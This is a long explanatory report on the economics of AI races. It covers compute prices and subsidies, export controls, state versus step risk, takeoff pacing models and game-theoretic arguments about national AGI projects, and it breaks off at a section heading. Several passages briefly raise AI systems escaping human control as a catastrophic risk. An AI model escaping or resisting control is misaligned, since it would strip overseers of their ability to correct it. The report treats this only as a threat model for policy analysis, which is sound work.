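Here s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80 percent chance. A and B measure how productive the developer is at safety and performance. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer puts more into safety. If θ is negative, better performance makes a system safer.

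Suppose compute becomes cheaper and a developer multiplies both X_s and X_p by c. The extra safety spending multiplies s, the odds of safety, by c^α. Performance rises by a factor of c^β, which multiplies s by c^(−θβ). The net effect is to multiply s by c^(α − θβ), so more compute reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues find that, if the developers are identical, this is exactly when a higher price of compute makes a safe outcome more likely.

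If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. Doubling all inputs then has these effects on a developer that starts with an 80 percent chance of avoiding a disaster:

| θ | Odds of safety change by a factor of | New chance of avoiding a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 74% |

The calculation assumes that developers keep dividing their compute in the same proportions, which they might not do if its price changed. Jensen and colleagues therefore solved the full model numerically for many combinations of inputs, and the condition held in all of them. This is not a mathematical proof, but it is good evidence about how the model behaves. (The paper's introduction states the condition the wrong way round, but the formal claim and the derivation agree with the version here.)

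Whether compute should be cheap or expensive then depends largely on θ, which nobody has measured for catastrophic risk. Some evidence suggests that performance and safety improve similarly with compute. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which language models trained to be helpful and ones trained to be harmless improved similarly with size. But a chatbot's harmlessness is a poor guide to the odds of controlling a much more capable AI. If α and β are about equal, cheaper compute is harmful whenever doubling performance would more than halve the odds of safety. That seems plausible for systems that might try to escape control, and less plausible for products that customers won't buy unless they are safe.

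### Subsidizing one developer

A government or cloud provider can offer one developer a discount on compute. In the model, a large enough discount makes a safe outcome almost certain. The developer's rivals can no longer compete, so it can worry less about performance and use its cheap compute for safety. But unless θ is low, a small discount can reduce safety, because the rivals stay in the race.

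This result assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. A developer that also wants more powerful AI for its own sake, or wants it sooner, may keep spending on performance even when no rival is close. A subsidy large enough to end the race would also create a dominant project, which would make a coup easier.

If the budget allows only a moderate discount, the best recipient depends on θ and on who can cause a disaster. In one set of examples, one developer gets twice as much performance as the other from the same compute, and a discount halves the price. If θ is fairly high, it is better to help the stronger developer, because a bigger lead reduces its pressure to cut corners. If θ is higher still, it is best to help neither. If θ is low and either developer could cause a disaster, helping the weaker one is better than helping the stronger one, because a wider gap would push the weaker one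 to cut corners. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to help the stronger developer whenever θ is greater than −1.

Jensen and colleagues find that giving the discount to the developer who cares more about safety is the right choice if only the winner can cause a disaster and the other developer thinks safety is trivially easy. If the two differ only somewhat, helping the more cautious one often increases the risk of disaster. Its rival falls behind and puts less effort into safety, and the cautious developer may not be able to make up for this by being even more careful.

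The same problem arises if one developer is more cautious because it expects to lose more from a disaster. In many of these cases, it is better to subsidize the less cautious developer, which neglects safety when it faces competition and so benefits most from less competition. The more cautious developer stays relatively careful even when it is behind. These results don't apply to a developer that cares only about safety, because every developer in the model wants to win.

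### How many firms share the compute

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of it into speed, so AGI is riskier when it arrives.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner on average, but whether it raises or lowers risk depends on whether the number of firms exceeds a critical value. Below that value, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, while above it they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, explains that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because developers can then spend more on both safety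 and capability.

Wioletta Dziuda, one of the researchers, points out that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part in the race. If others are racing anyway, the firm may as well try to win, even if it expects the outcome to be bad. This could explain why some company leaders warn about AI while investing billions in it. It also means such firms may sincerely support rules that slow everyone down.

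Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, rather than simply restricting resources. A cautious public project could also help, even though it adds a competitor. According to UChicago Harris, it would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. A public project focused mainly on speed would presumably lose this advantage. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say that such policies can improve welfare in some environments, so the case for each one depends on the market in which it is used.

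### Export controls and compute caps

Export controls, which limit a rival country's access to chips, are most valuable if the leading country wants to slow down. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

Compute matters this much because the leader has stopped. At first, about 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from knowledge spreading from the leader. As the gap closes, there is less left to copy, so the follower relies increasingly on its own research. The 12-month figure depends on this research being slow, at only 13 percent of the leader's speed at the same capability and date. If a real follower's research is faster, export controls have so far delayed it by less than that.

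If both countries pause AI development while their compute keeps growing, the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. The capability gap hasn't changed, and the follower still has much less compute than the leader. To support a long pause, a policy therefore has to stop or at least slow the growth of the follower's compute, as well as keep its stock of chips smaller than the leader's.

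The work by Jensen and colleagues suggests another effect of export controls, since making chips scarce for one developer is similar to raising the price it pays for them. Unless θ is low, this should usually increase safety if the race is close. It could reduce safety if the developer facing the controls was far enough ahead to be careful without losing its lead. If the controls instead turn a close race into one with a clear leader, the benefit depends on whether the leader uses its lead to be more careful, as with a merger of American projects.

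A cap on the largest training runs has different risks because it lets trailing labs catch up, which makes the race closer, and can create an overhang if it ends suddenly. AI Impacts suggests raising the cap gradually, or requiring safety tests of large training runs instead of a cap that expires. It also says that making compute more expensive doesn't create the same kind of overhang, because labs don't build up a stock of cheap chips that they aren't yet allowed to use fully. A tax on chips might therefore be safer than a cap that slows development equally, though suddenly repealing a high tax could still cause a jump.

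A tax or cap on compute leaves labs with less compute for safety as well as for capability. These policies are therefore most attractive when many firms are competing and safety gets much harder as performance rises. If there are few firms and safety improves easily with compute, they could do more harm than good. It is unclear from the two models whether they would help when only one of these conditions holds, because neither model includes both.

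Regulators could instead limit how labs use their compute. The AI Futures Project gives the example of requiring each lab to devote at least 70 percent of its compute to customers and at least 25 percent to published safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research, and safety research would grow as labs gained compute. But regulators would have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which is much harder than counting chips. Work that makes a model follow instructions better, for example, could count as either.

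## When does slowing development lower risk?

Limits on compute, like most restrictions on AI labs, slow development. A slower pace lowers risk if people use the extra time to make AI safer and not too much can go wrong in the meantime. Slowing down gives some dangers more time to grow, while others come with each advance, however long it takes.

### Danger per month and danger per advance

State risk is the danger of staying in a situation, and step risk (or transition risk) is the danger of moving to a new one. An asteroid strike is a state risk because the total chance of one grows as long as nobody can deflect asteroids. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, though a few people had mentioned it earlier. Bostrom thought the state risks of a world without advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of building it. According to *Superintelligence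 27*, this was a large part of why he didn't welcome faster progress in hardware.

AI development carries both state risk and step risk. State risk grows the longer a model is in use, because the model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step risk comes from training a stronger model, whose properties nobody knows yet. Slowing down can lower the total risk only if people learn more about safety in the meantime. Otherwise, it adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged.

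Suppose that capability rises steadily over a takeoff of either 18 or 36 months. The hazard is the rate per month at which a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. After t months, safety research has multiplied every hazard by e^(−0.086t), which is a cut of about 64 percent in the first year. (The 0.086 comes from Gan's takeoff model, described below.) Adding up the hazard over a takeoff of T months gives the cumulative hazard. For a step hazard that would total 0.5 without any learning, it is

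0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.086T)) / (0.086T)

and for a constant state hazard of 0.02 a month, it is

0.02 × (1 − e^(−0.086T)) / 0.086

A cumulative hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so 0.25 corresponds to 22 percent. The table gives both results, along with some variations on the state hazard:

| Source of danger | Cumulative hazard, 18 months | Cumulative hazard, 36 months |
|---|---|---|
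| Step hazard, 0.5 in total before learning | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| State hazard of 0.02 a month, ending with takeoff | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| The same state hazard, continuing after takeoff | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| State hazard rising from 0 to 0.04 a month, ending with takeoff | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| The same rising hazard, staying at 0.04 after takeoff | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Slowing down lowers risk in the first row because researchers know more by the time labs take most of the steps, but raises it in the second because the danger lasts longer. If a takeoff has both dangers, slowing down lowers the total risk from 0.44 to 0.38. It would raise the total if the constant state hazard were above about 0.051 a month.

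State risk is only sometimes a reason to hurry. In the second row, finishing early helps only because the danger ends with takeoff. If the hazard and the safety research both continue afterward, the pace makes no difference. If the hazard rises with capability, a slower pace postpones the greatest danger until researchers know more.

### When faster growth is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that speeding up technology usually lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens. Their simplest model has only state risk, and the hazard depends on the level of technology, A. Society has to pass through every level, and it spends less time at each one if technology grows faster. If δ(A) is the hazard at level A and Ȧ is the speed of growth there, cumulative hazard is

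∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

Doubling the speed at every level halves this total. If the total is infinite, a catastrophe is certain, and faster growth can't make that worse. Stopping for good is the worst choice in this model, since even a small constant hazard eventually leads to catastrophe.

The model gives no reason to expect that later technology will be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add one: a government that can give up some consumption to reduce risk. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. The hazard first rises with technology and then falls. In one simulation, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and civilization has about a 65 percent chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

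Whether slower growth lowers step risk depends on how the hazard rate changes with speed. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time, so total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1). Slower growth therefore lowers risk if ζ is above 1, makes no difference if ζ is 1, and raises risk if ζ is below 1. A value above 1 might be realistic if people can't oversee many new technologies at once.

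The threshold can be much higher if the government responds well. At the values used in the simulation, it rises from 1 to 5 if the government is already making sacrifices for safety. But this increase assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments, as wastewater monitoring can for several biology labs. That assumption is less true of protective equipment, which every lab needs.

The revised paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is usually positive and could easily be high. The argument covers technology as a whole and assumes that faster growth speeds up protective technology as much as dangerous technology. The 2024 version includes a counterexample in which danger grows with technology, but protection improves over time regardless of how fast technology advances. In that case, speeding up technology can reduce a positive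 chance of survival to zero.

In the worked example, safety research also advances with calendar time, while labs decide how fast capability grows. One can therefore consistently think that the world should grow faster and that AI capability should grow more slowly. Whether slowing AI capability lowers risk depends on whether safety keeps improving during the slowdown.

### The value of a month

Gan's takeoff model combines state risk, step risk and learning. In it, capability research speeds up as labs' compute grows and as their AI models get better at helping with the research. By the end of takeoff, the same amount of compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the start.

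Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. A lab that spends 5 percent of its compute on safety adds 0.086 to the stock each month, and quadrupling that share makes learning 1.5 times as fast. With F for capability, which goes from 0 to 1, and Ḟ for the speed of progress, the hazard is

[h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard at each capability level, and k is the step hazard per unit of progress. Knowledge reduces both, and it protects later models just as well as current ones.

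Gan's "value of a month" is how much cumulative hazard falls if labs do a little less capability research and takeoff lasts one month longer. Labs then reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but they also spend longer at that level. In an 18-month takeoff, the added knowledge from an extra month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.108 and the longer exposure raises it by 0.026, for a net value of 0.083 after rounding. If the same danger is concentrated in a nine-month takeoff, the longer exposure raises hazard by 0.064 and the net value is only about 0.046.

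Without safety learning, the value of a month is negative at every speed, and neither racing labs nor a rule binding all of them would slow development. The same is true if all the danger comes from a constant state hazard that ends with takeoff, as in the second row of the table above.

A lab may not want the extra month even if its value is positive. Gan compares labs that race with labs under a common rule, which sets one research share for all of them to maximize their joint profits, accounting for the risk of catastrophe. Under the rule, labs should accept another month if its value exceeds 0.25 percent, the monthly rate at which they discount later profits. When three labs race, each requires a value above 8.3 percent. Each still discounts at 0.25 percent, but it counts only a third of the danger it adds, which raises the requirement to 0.75 percent. The chance to gain a commercial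 lead adds the remaining 7.5 percentage points.

| Who sets the pace | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Compute doubles every six months, so it would grow almost 3,000-fold over the 69 months in the last row, and labs would have to keep all but a tiny fraction of it out of capability research. The middle row is more realistic if a foreign rival would catch up after about a year, but the risk is still close to 50 percent. Labs could also spend more on safety. If every lab spent 25 percent of its compute on it, the probability of catastrophe would be 54 percent with racing and 4 percent under the common rule.

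### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. The group offers them "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment.

The rate of safety learning, which determines whether delay is worthwhile, has an even weaker basis, because Gan derives it from a guess about a different policy. The AI Futures Project guesses that government risk caps could cut the 75 percent risk to about 40 percent. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff would do the same, and calculates that safety knowledge would have to grow at 0.086 a month. A year of learning at that rate lowers the cumulative hazard of the takeoff that follows from 1.39 to 0.49. State risk during the pause adds about 0.02, which brings the total to 0.51, equivalent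 to a 40 percent risk.

Gan also stops counting danger when takeoff ends, reasoning that a very capable AI still under human control could help align its successors. If AI stayed dangerous afterward, total risk would be higher at any pace, but labs would have less reason to hurry because finishing takeoff would no longer end the danger. The model also leaves out dangers unrelated to AI. If advanced AI would reduce the risk of nuclear war or pandemics, each month of delay adds risk that Gan's figures don't include.

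Some inputs make the model break down. Gan chooses the strength of competition so that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, but in some cases no strength of competition produces that result:

- Takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months.
- The risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent.
- State risk makes up more than about 79 percent of the danger.
- A year's pause would still leave a risk above about 49 percent.

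In a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals spend 50 percent would do better by almost stopping or by racing as fast as possible. This is a problem for Gan's explanation of why labs race at a particular speed, but it doesn't imply that delay would be harmful. If competition keeps its original strength in the nine-month case, labs race at the highest speed the model allows, and the probability of catastrophe is 77 percent, compared with 10 percent under the common rule.

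Slowing down also helps under a much lower estimate of the danger. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule cuts it to 4 percent. The size of the benefit is therefore quite uncertain, but in this model slowing down fairly reliably lowers risk as long as safety research keeps working.

### When only one lab slows down

Suppose only one of the three labs adopts the common rule's pace. If its rivals changed nothing, cumulative hazard would fall by about a third, from 1.39 to 0.94, because that lab had been producing a third of the hazard. The probability of catastrophe would still be 61 percent. In Gan's model, the rivals respond by cutting capability research from 50 to 35 percent of their compute, which lowers the probability to 57 percent. The total reduction is only 27 percent of what a common rule would achieve.

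The two rivals slow down because the first lab has practically left the race. Each now has an even chance of winning instead of one in three, so it gains a little less by going faster. But they are still racing each other, and each still ignores most of the danger it causes.

Restraint can also make rivals speed up. With three labs, a small amount of restraint by one makes the others speed up if the prize for commercial leadership is worth less than three times what each lab keeps whether it wins or not, and slow down if it is worth more. In Gan's baseline the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so a small amount of restraint has no effect on rivals. They slow down in the example only because the restraint is large.

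A voluntary agreement among all three labs wouldn't hold in Gan's model, since each lab would gain by breaking it. The labs choose their pace once, so they can't react if another lab cheats. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can react, which is why restraint is sometimes stable there.

### Does safety research need stronger models?

In Gan's model, a month of safety research is equally productive whether the labs' AI systems are weak or strong. If researchers can learn about a system's dangers only by studying that system, slower development might not leave them better prepared for each advance.

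In an extreme version of the worked example, safety knowledge grows with capability instead of time and reaches the same total by the end of takeoff as it did in the 18-month case. Extending takeoff to 36 months then leaves the cumulative step hazard at 0.25 and doubles the constant state hazard from 0.18 to 0.37. The dangers are the same as before, but slowing down now raises the total hazard from 0.44 to 0.62 instead of lowering it to 0.38, as it did when knowledge grew with time.

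Researchers probably need both a model to study and time to study it, so it matters a great deal when the extra months from a slowdown come. The AI Futures Project thinks delay late in takeoff is much more valuable than delay at the start, because going too fast is more dangerous late in takeoff and more capable AIs can help with alignment and with governing the technology. A fixed limit on the share of compute for capability research puts most of the extra time at the start, when it is less valuable.

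Gan's common rule has this problem too. It makes takeoff 51 months longer, but the second half of the capability range still takes less than five months, compared with about three at full speed. If only models in that second half were useful for safety research, the rule would add less than two months of useful learning.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also points out that knowledge gained early can protect against every later danger, while waiting to learn leaves the first part of takeoff unprotected. But knowledge about early models may lose its value as AI changes. A late pause also means that state risk continues while the most dangerous models already exist. Whether to delay early or late therefore depends on how well lessons from weaker models apply to stronger ones.

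Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites an argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that such research achieves much more now than it did a few years ago, thanks to current models. If he is right, that is a reason to reach useful models before slowing down. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) similarly recommends, for many of the cases he considers, developing AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

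### When to stop waiting

More productive safety research doesn't always justify a longer delay. Bostrom finds that launching advanced AI early is favored both when safety progress is very fast, because a short wait removes most of the danger, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The longest delays are worthwhile when progress is between these extremes. Gan's value of a month also rises and then falls as safety research becomes more productive.

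*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) recommends delaying launch until further waiting would raise the chance of a safe launch by a proportion no greater than the background risk of some other catastrophe over the same period. Suppose that a launch today has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that this risk falls at a rate of 10 percent a year. If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, it is best to launch in about 30 years, when the risk from AI has fallen to 1 percent. If the background risk is 1 percent a year, it is best to launch in about eight years, when the risk from AI is still 9 percent.

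The answer also depends on whose survival counts. Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only people alive now, and he hopes that superintelligence could cure diseases and aging. He assumes that without it, people have an average of 40 years left, which is a risk of death of roughly 2.5 percent a year. With the same risk from AI as in the example, Binder's rule then gives almost no reason to wait. A delay could therefore improve humanity's chances of long-term survival but reduce the life expectancy of people alive today. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work, so his conclusions are not about how to minimize existential risk.

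### Whether anyone uses the time

A pause doesn't require labs to do safety research, and they might use their spare chips to serve more customers instead. In Gan's model, half of the usual safety learning continues even if labs give it no compute. A year's pause without safety compute would still reduce later hazards by about 40 percent, compared with 64 percent if labs kept up their normal safety work. If learning without compute is slower than Gan assumes, the reduction would be smaller.

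Racing labs can also respond to safety improvements by going faster. If safety research is 25 percent more productive than in Gan's baseline, the risk at the original pace falls from 75 to 63 percent. But labs respond by raising the share of compute they use for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Better safety research therefore lowers risk more when combined with a binding limit on pace.

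Governments also need time to set rules, train inspectors and decide what to do if a model behaves dangerously. The AI Futures Project thinks the best form of pacing would rely on independent experts who estimate each company's risk. It doubts that this system would be easy to run well, because it would need enough competent assessors and companies would press them to report low risks. It also worries that companies would focus on keeping near-term risk low and neglect the long-term alignment research that the delay was meant to allow.

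Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume in their more optimistic results that governments use growing wealth well, and they acknowledge that bad policy could reduce or even reverse the benefit of faster growth. Bad policy could similarly undo the benefit of slower AI development. An extra year could lower risk a lot if researchers test strong models and governments act on the results, but if neither happens, the year mostly adds state risk.

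## When does government involvement help and when does it harm?

Government involvement can raise or lower the risk from AI depending on what the government does, even when all other conditions are fixed. A limit that binds every lab needs a government to enforce it, but governments can also fund AI research, take over labs or buy AI for their armies. Inspecting a lab's precautions may make AI safer, while a secret weapons program run by the same government may make it more dangerous.

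| Form of involvement | How it can help | How it can harm | What the sign mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and audits | Labs gain less by skipping precautions | Useful work slows down for little safety | How dangerous the technology is, and whether regulators can tell |
| Funding and public projects | Careful developers get ahead | One more competitor joins the race | Whether the money depends on safety |
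| Owning or directing a lab | Domestic racing ends and model weights are harder to steal | Rival countries take fright, and power gathers in few hands | Rivals' reactions and checks on the executive |
| Military use | Defenses improve | Fewer people are in a position to refuse an illegal order | Checks on the executive |

Four conditions come up repeatedly. The first is how much time remains before very powerful AI, because inspection agencies and treaties take years to set up. The second is whether the state is competent enough to tell a dangerous system from a safe one. The third is whether courts, legislatures and the public can restrain the executive. The fourth is how rival countries respond, since they might show restraint, race faster or attack.

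### Rules made before anyone knows the risk

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race of many rounds between two teams. A team can take precautions, which cost money and keep its speed at 1, or skip them and advance at a higher speed, s. The first to finish wins a large prize, which the teams share if they tie. A team that always skips precautions has a probability r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained. Over time, teams copy whichever strategy earns more.

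In a short race, the prize matters far more than any income along the way. Suppose a careless team works s times as fast as a careful one but has a probability r of disaster. Two careful teams then produce more than two careless ones if r is above 1 − 1/s. But care spreads without outside help only if r is above 1 − 1/(3s), because a careless team always beats a careful one to the prize unless disaster strikes. At s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, teams skip precautions even though they would all do better by taking them, and Han and colleagues think only this range calls for regulation.

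In the model, careful teams can then punish careless ones by slowing them down, for instance by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to work with them. Punishing also slows the team that does it. If a sanction brings both teams to a halt, careful behavior spreads whenever r is above 33 percent, which is exactly when such behavior is worthwhile for the group.

A government can impose a harsher sanction, one that stops the careless team and costs the careful one nothing. Applying the same model to this case at s = 1.5, care spreads however low the risk is. The table shows the total benefit to the two teams, where 1 is what two careful teams produce:

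| Risk of disaster from skipping precautions | Benefit without sanctions | Benefit with the harsh sanction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.35 (both careless) | 1 |
| 60% | 0.60 (both careless) | 1 |
| 80% | 1 (both careful) | 1 |

At 10 percent, the teams lose about a quarter of the benefit because of the sanction, which is why Han and colleagues call sanctions "a double-edged sword". In their model, sanctions can raise or lower the overall benefit, but they never make a disaster more likely, so someone who cared only about avoiding disaster would always want them.

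A regulator who doesn't know whether the risk is 10 or 60 percent has to make a bet. The harsh sanction loses 0.35 if the risk is 10 percent and gains 0.40 if it is 60 percent, so it is worthwhile on average if the chance of the higher risk is above about 47 percent. Waiting for better evidence is also a bet, because in a short race the evidence may not arrive until after a disaster.

The odds look quite different if a disaster hurts people outside the team that caused it, which the model leaves out. Suppose each disaster also costs the rest of the world nine times the value of the prize. At s = 1.5, precautions are then worthwhile at any risk above 3.3 percent instead of 33. The sanction is now better at a risk of 10 percent as well as at 60, and it still makes no difference at 80, where teams are careful anyway. Han and colleagues' warning about overregulation therefore applies much better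 to products whose failures mostly ruin their makers than to AI that could cause a global catastrophe. (A real rule could still raise the risk of catastrophe in other ways, such as by driving development to a country with weaker rules.)

Governments can also try to assess the risk before they commit themselves. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government, and some operators of critical infrastructure, access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Thirty days of testing could reveal much about how criminals might misuse a model, but it comes too late to reveal the danger of training the model. Developers can also decline to provide access.

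Rewards avoid the problem of overregulation because they speed up careful teams instead of slowing careless ones. In Han and colleagues' model, careful teams reward each other with staff, knowledge or other support. If this raises their speed from 1 to 1.5, the risk level above which care spreads by itself falls from 78 to 67 percent. That is a much smaller change than the harsh sanction makes, so rewards would have to be very large to replace sanctions entirely.

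A government grant could work the same way if it depended on taking precautions. The compute discounts that Jensen and colleagues study don't have this condition, which is partly why a moderate discount can make a race less safe. A cautious public project might help even though it adds a competitor, as Dziuda suggests, but it would have to stay cautious when it fell behind.

### The case against a national race

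In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to acquire it would defeat its own purpose. They grant two assumptions that supporters of a race need: that superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task) would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to protect themselves.

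If both assumptions are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival, since superintelligence might be able to disable their nuclear deterrents. They would have a reason to attack data centers and chip factories before the project was finished. An attack would risk nuclear war with the United States, but a rival might think it could limit the conflict by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this danger. The rival could fail to understand what superintelligence means, but this contradicts the second assumption. The project could be secret, but this is unlikely at the scale it would need. Or the rival could believe it might win, which requires a close race.

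A long lead gives the leader time to be careful, but it also gives a country that has fallen behind more reason to use force. Models of racing companies leave out this second effect.

The next danger is loss of control. Superintelligence would be decisive only if its abilities grew very fast, since rivals could otherwise keep up or intervene, and control would be hardest during such rapid growth. An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces could presumably also defeat those of the country that built it. A race would leave less time to prepare.

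Even if the AI stayed under control, whoever controlled it would have enormous power at home. Katzke and Futerman think such power would probably be incompatible with democratic checks and balances. A race makes the problem worse because the project would have to be quick and secret, leaving the public no say. An American project might therefore destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

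Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma. Each would prefer that nobody race to build superintelligence, and would race only if it expected others to. If they could verify that nobody was building it, they could all hold back.

This is a strong reply to people who want to race because superintelligence would be decisive. It doesn't apply to people who expect AI to strengthen armies and economies gradually. The argument is also incomplete, because Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. Only the other two dangers would deter a government that believed superintelligence would be decisive and easy to control.

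Their optimism about verification looks harder to defend now. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, two conditions that arms control has usually required. But leading American companies use the same kinds of chips to serve customers and to develop stronger models, so an inspector who counted chips couldn't tell how they were being used. A separate government project would be easier to identify than a commercial lab that gradually approached superintelligence.

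### What a state can do that a company can't

The main arguments for a state project are security and an end to domestic racing. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* lists some advantages the federal government has that no company can replicate: classified intelligence, secure computing environments, expertise in defending against cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, and the ability to coordinate with other countries. These would help a great deal in protecting a model's weights from foreign intelligence services. A government can also order American labs to stop racing each other, which no lab can do.

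Neither argument clearly requires the government to own anything. OpenAI uses its list to support a federal safety framework. The government could also share warnings about spies or lend secure facilities while the companies stayed private. A common limit on capability research, like the one in Gan's model, could end domestic racing just as well as a merger could.

Government ownership becomes more attractive if companies can evade such rules, because directing researchers is easier than inspecting their work. A single Western project would make this even easier, but it would also concentrate power. If the government took over labs in the middle of a fast takeoff, the disruption could take up months when time was most valuable. Heavy security also makes an international agreement harder to verify, because measures that keep out spies also keep out foreign inspectors.

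### When racing pays

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the choice between racing and restraint with four numbers. Two countries each choose a normal pace or an accelerated one with fewer precautions. One or the other is certain to develop AGI. The first gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

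With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 25 percent, a country can expect these payoffs:

| The country's choice | Rival keeps to the normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 6 | 4 − c |
| Accelerate | 8 − c | 6 − c |

If c is below 2, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. Both end up with 6 − c when they could have had 6, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 2, a country whose rival holds back does better by holding back too, so mutual restraint is stable. In general, the cost has to exceed (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is what a country can expect to gain by accelerating alone. The table changes one number at a time:

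| Assumption | Mutual restraint is stable if c is above |
|---|---|
| The example above | 2 |
| Accelerating almost guarantees victory (x = 5%) | 3.6 |
| Accelerating barely helps (x = 45%) | 0.4 |
| The first country gets twice as much (A = 20) | 4.5 |
| The second country gets as much as the first (B = 10) | 0 |

Katzke and Futerman in effect argue that A can't be very large unless c is also large, because an AI powerful enough to be worth racing for is also powerful enough to provoke a war or escape control. Abraham and colleagues treat A and c as independent and suggest linking them in future work. Even if A and c do rise together, Katzke and Futerman's argument holds at x = 25 percent only if c is more than a quarter of the gap between A and B.

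Mutual restraint is never the only stable outcome in this example. However large c is, a country whose rival accelerates gains 2 by accelerating too, because it incurs c either way. Two governments could therefore agree that a race would be terrible and still race, each because it expected the other to. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries need ways to verify each other's actions, as well as a shared view of the danger.

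This assumes that one reckless country is as dangerous as two. If a second country's acceleration raised the harm by more than 2, that country would do better to hold back even while its rival raced. Cautious governments would then have a reason to show restraint without an agreement. The assumption is reasonable if the danger comes mainly from whichever project finishes first, but less so if every project could lose control of its AI or start a war.

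In a longer version of the model, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and until it does, countries earn returns from ordinary AI. A country gets C a round if both hold back and F if it accelerates alone. If p is the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round, mutual restraint is stable when

C − F > ((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c)

Abraham and colleagues say that a low chance of AGI in each round makes restraint easier, but this is true only in some cases. A longer wait for AGI does help when c is 1, which makes the last bracket 1 as well. If AGI then has a 50 percent chance of arriving in each round, the payoff per round from restraint has to be at least 1 higher than the payoff from acceleration. If the chance is 10 percent, it has to be only 0.11 higher.

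Now suppose c is 3, so the bracket is −1. At a 50 percent chance per round, restraint is stable even if acceleration yields up to 1 more until AGI arrives. At 10 percent, it is stable only if acceleration yields no more than 0.11 extra. If countries hold back only because AGI is dangerous, and faster development is more profitable until AGI arrives, a longer wait makes restraint harder. This case may be more realistic, since companies earn money from each new model.

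If countries can see what their rivals did in earlier rounds, they can also threaten to accelerate permanently once a rival does. The threat only works if they can detect violations, and relations between the United States and China don't yet help much with that. According to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), in the fall of 2026 the president rejected calls for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

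The model also assumes that governments decide how fast their countries develop AI. In the United States, companies have mostly decided this for themselves.

### An accord without a speed limit

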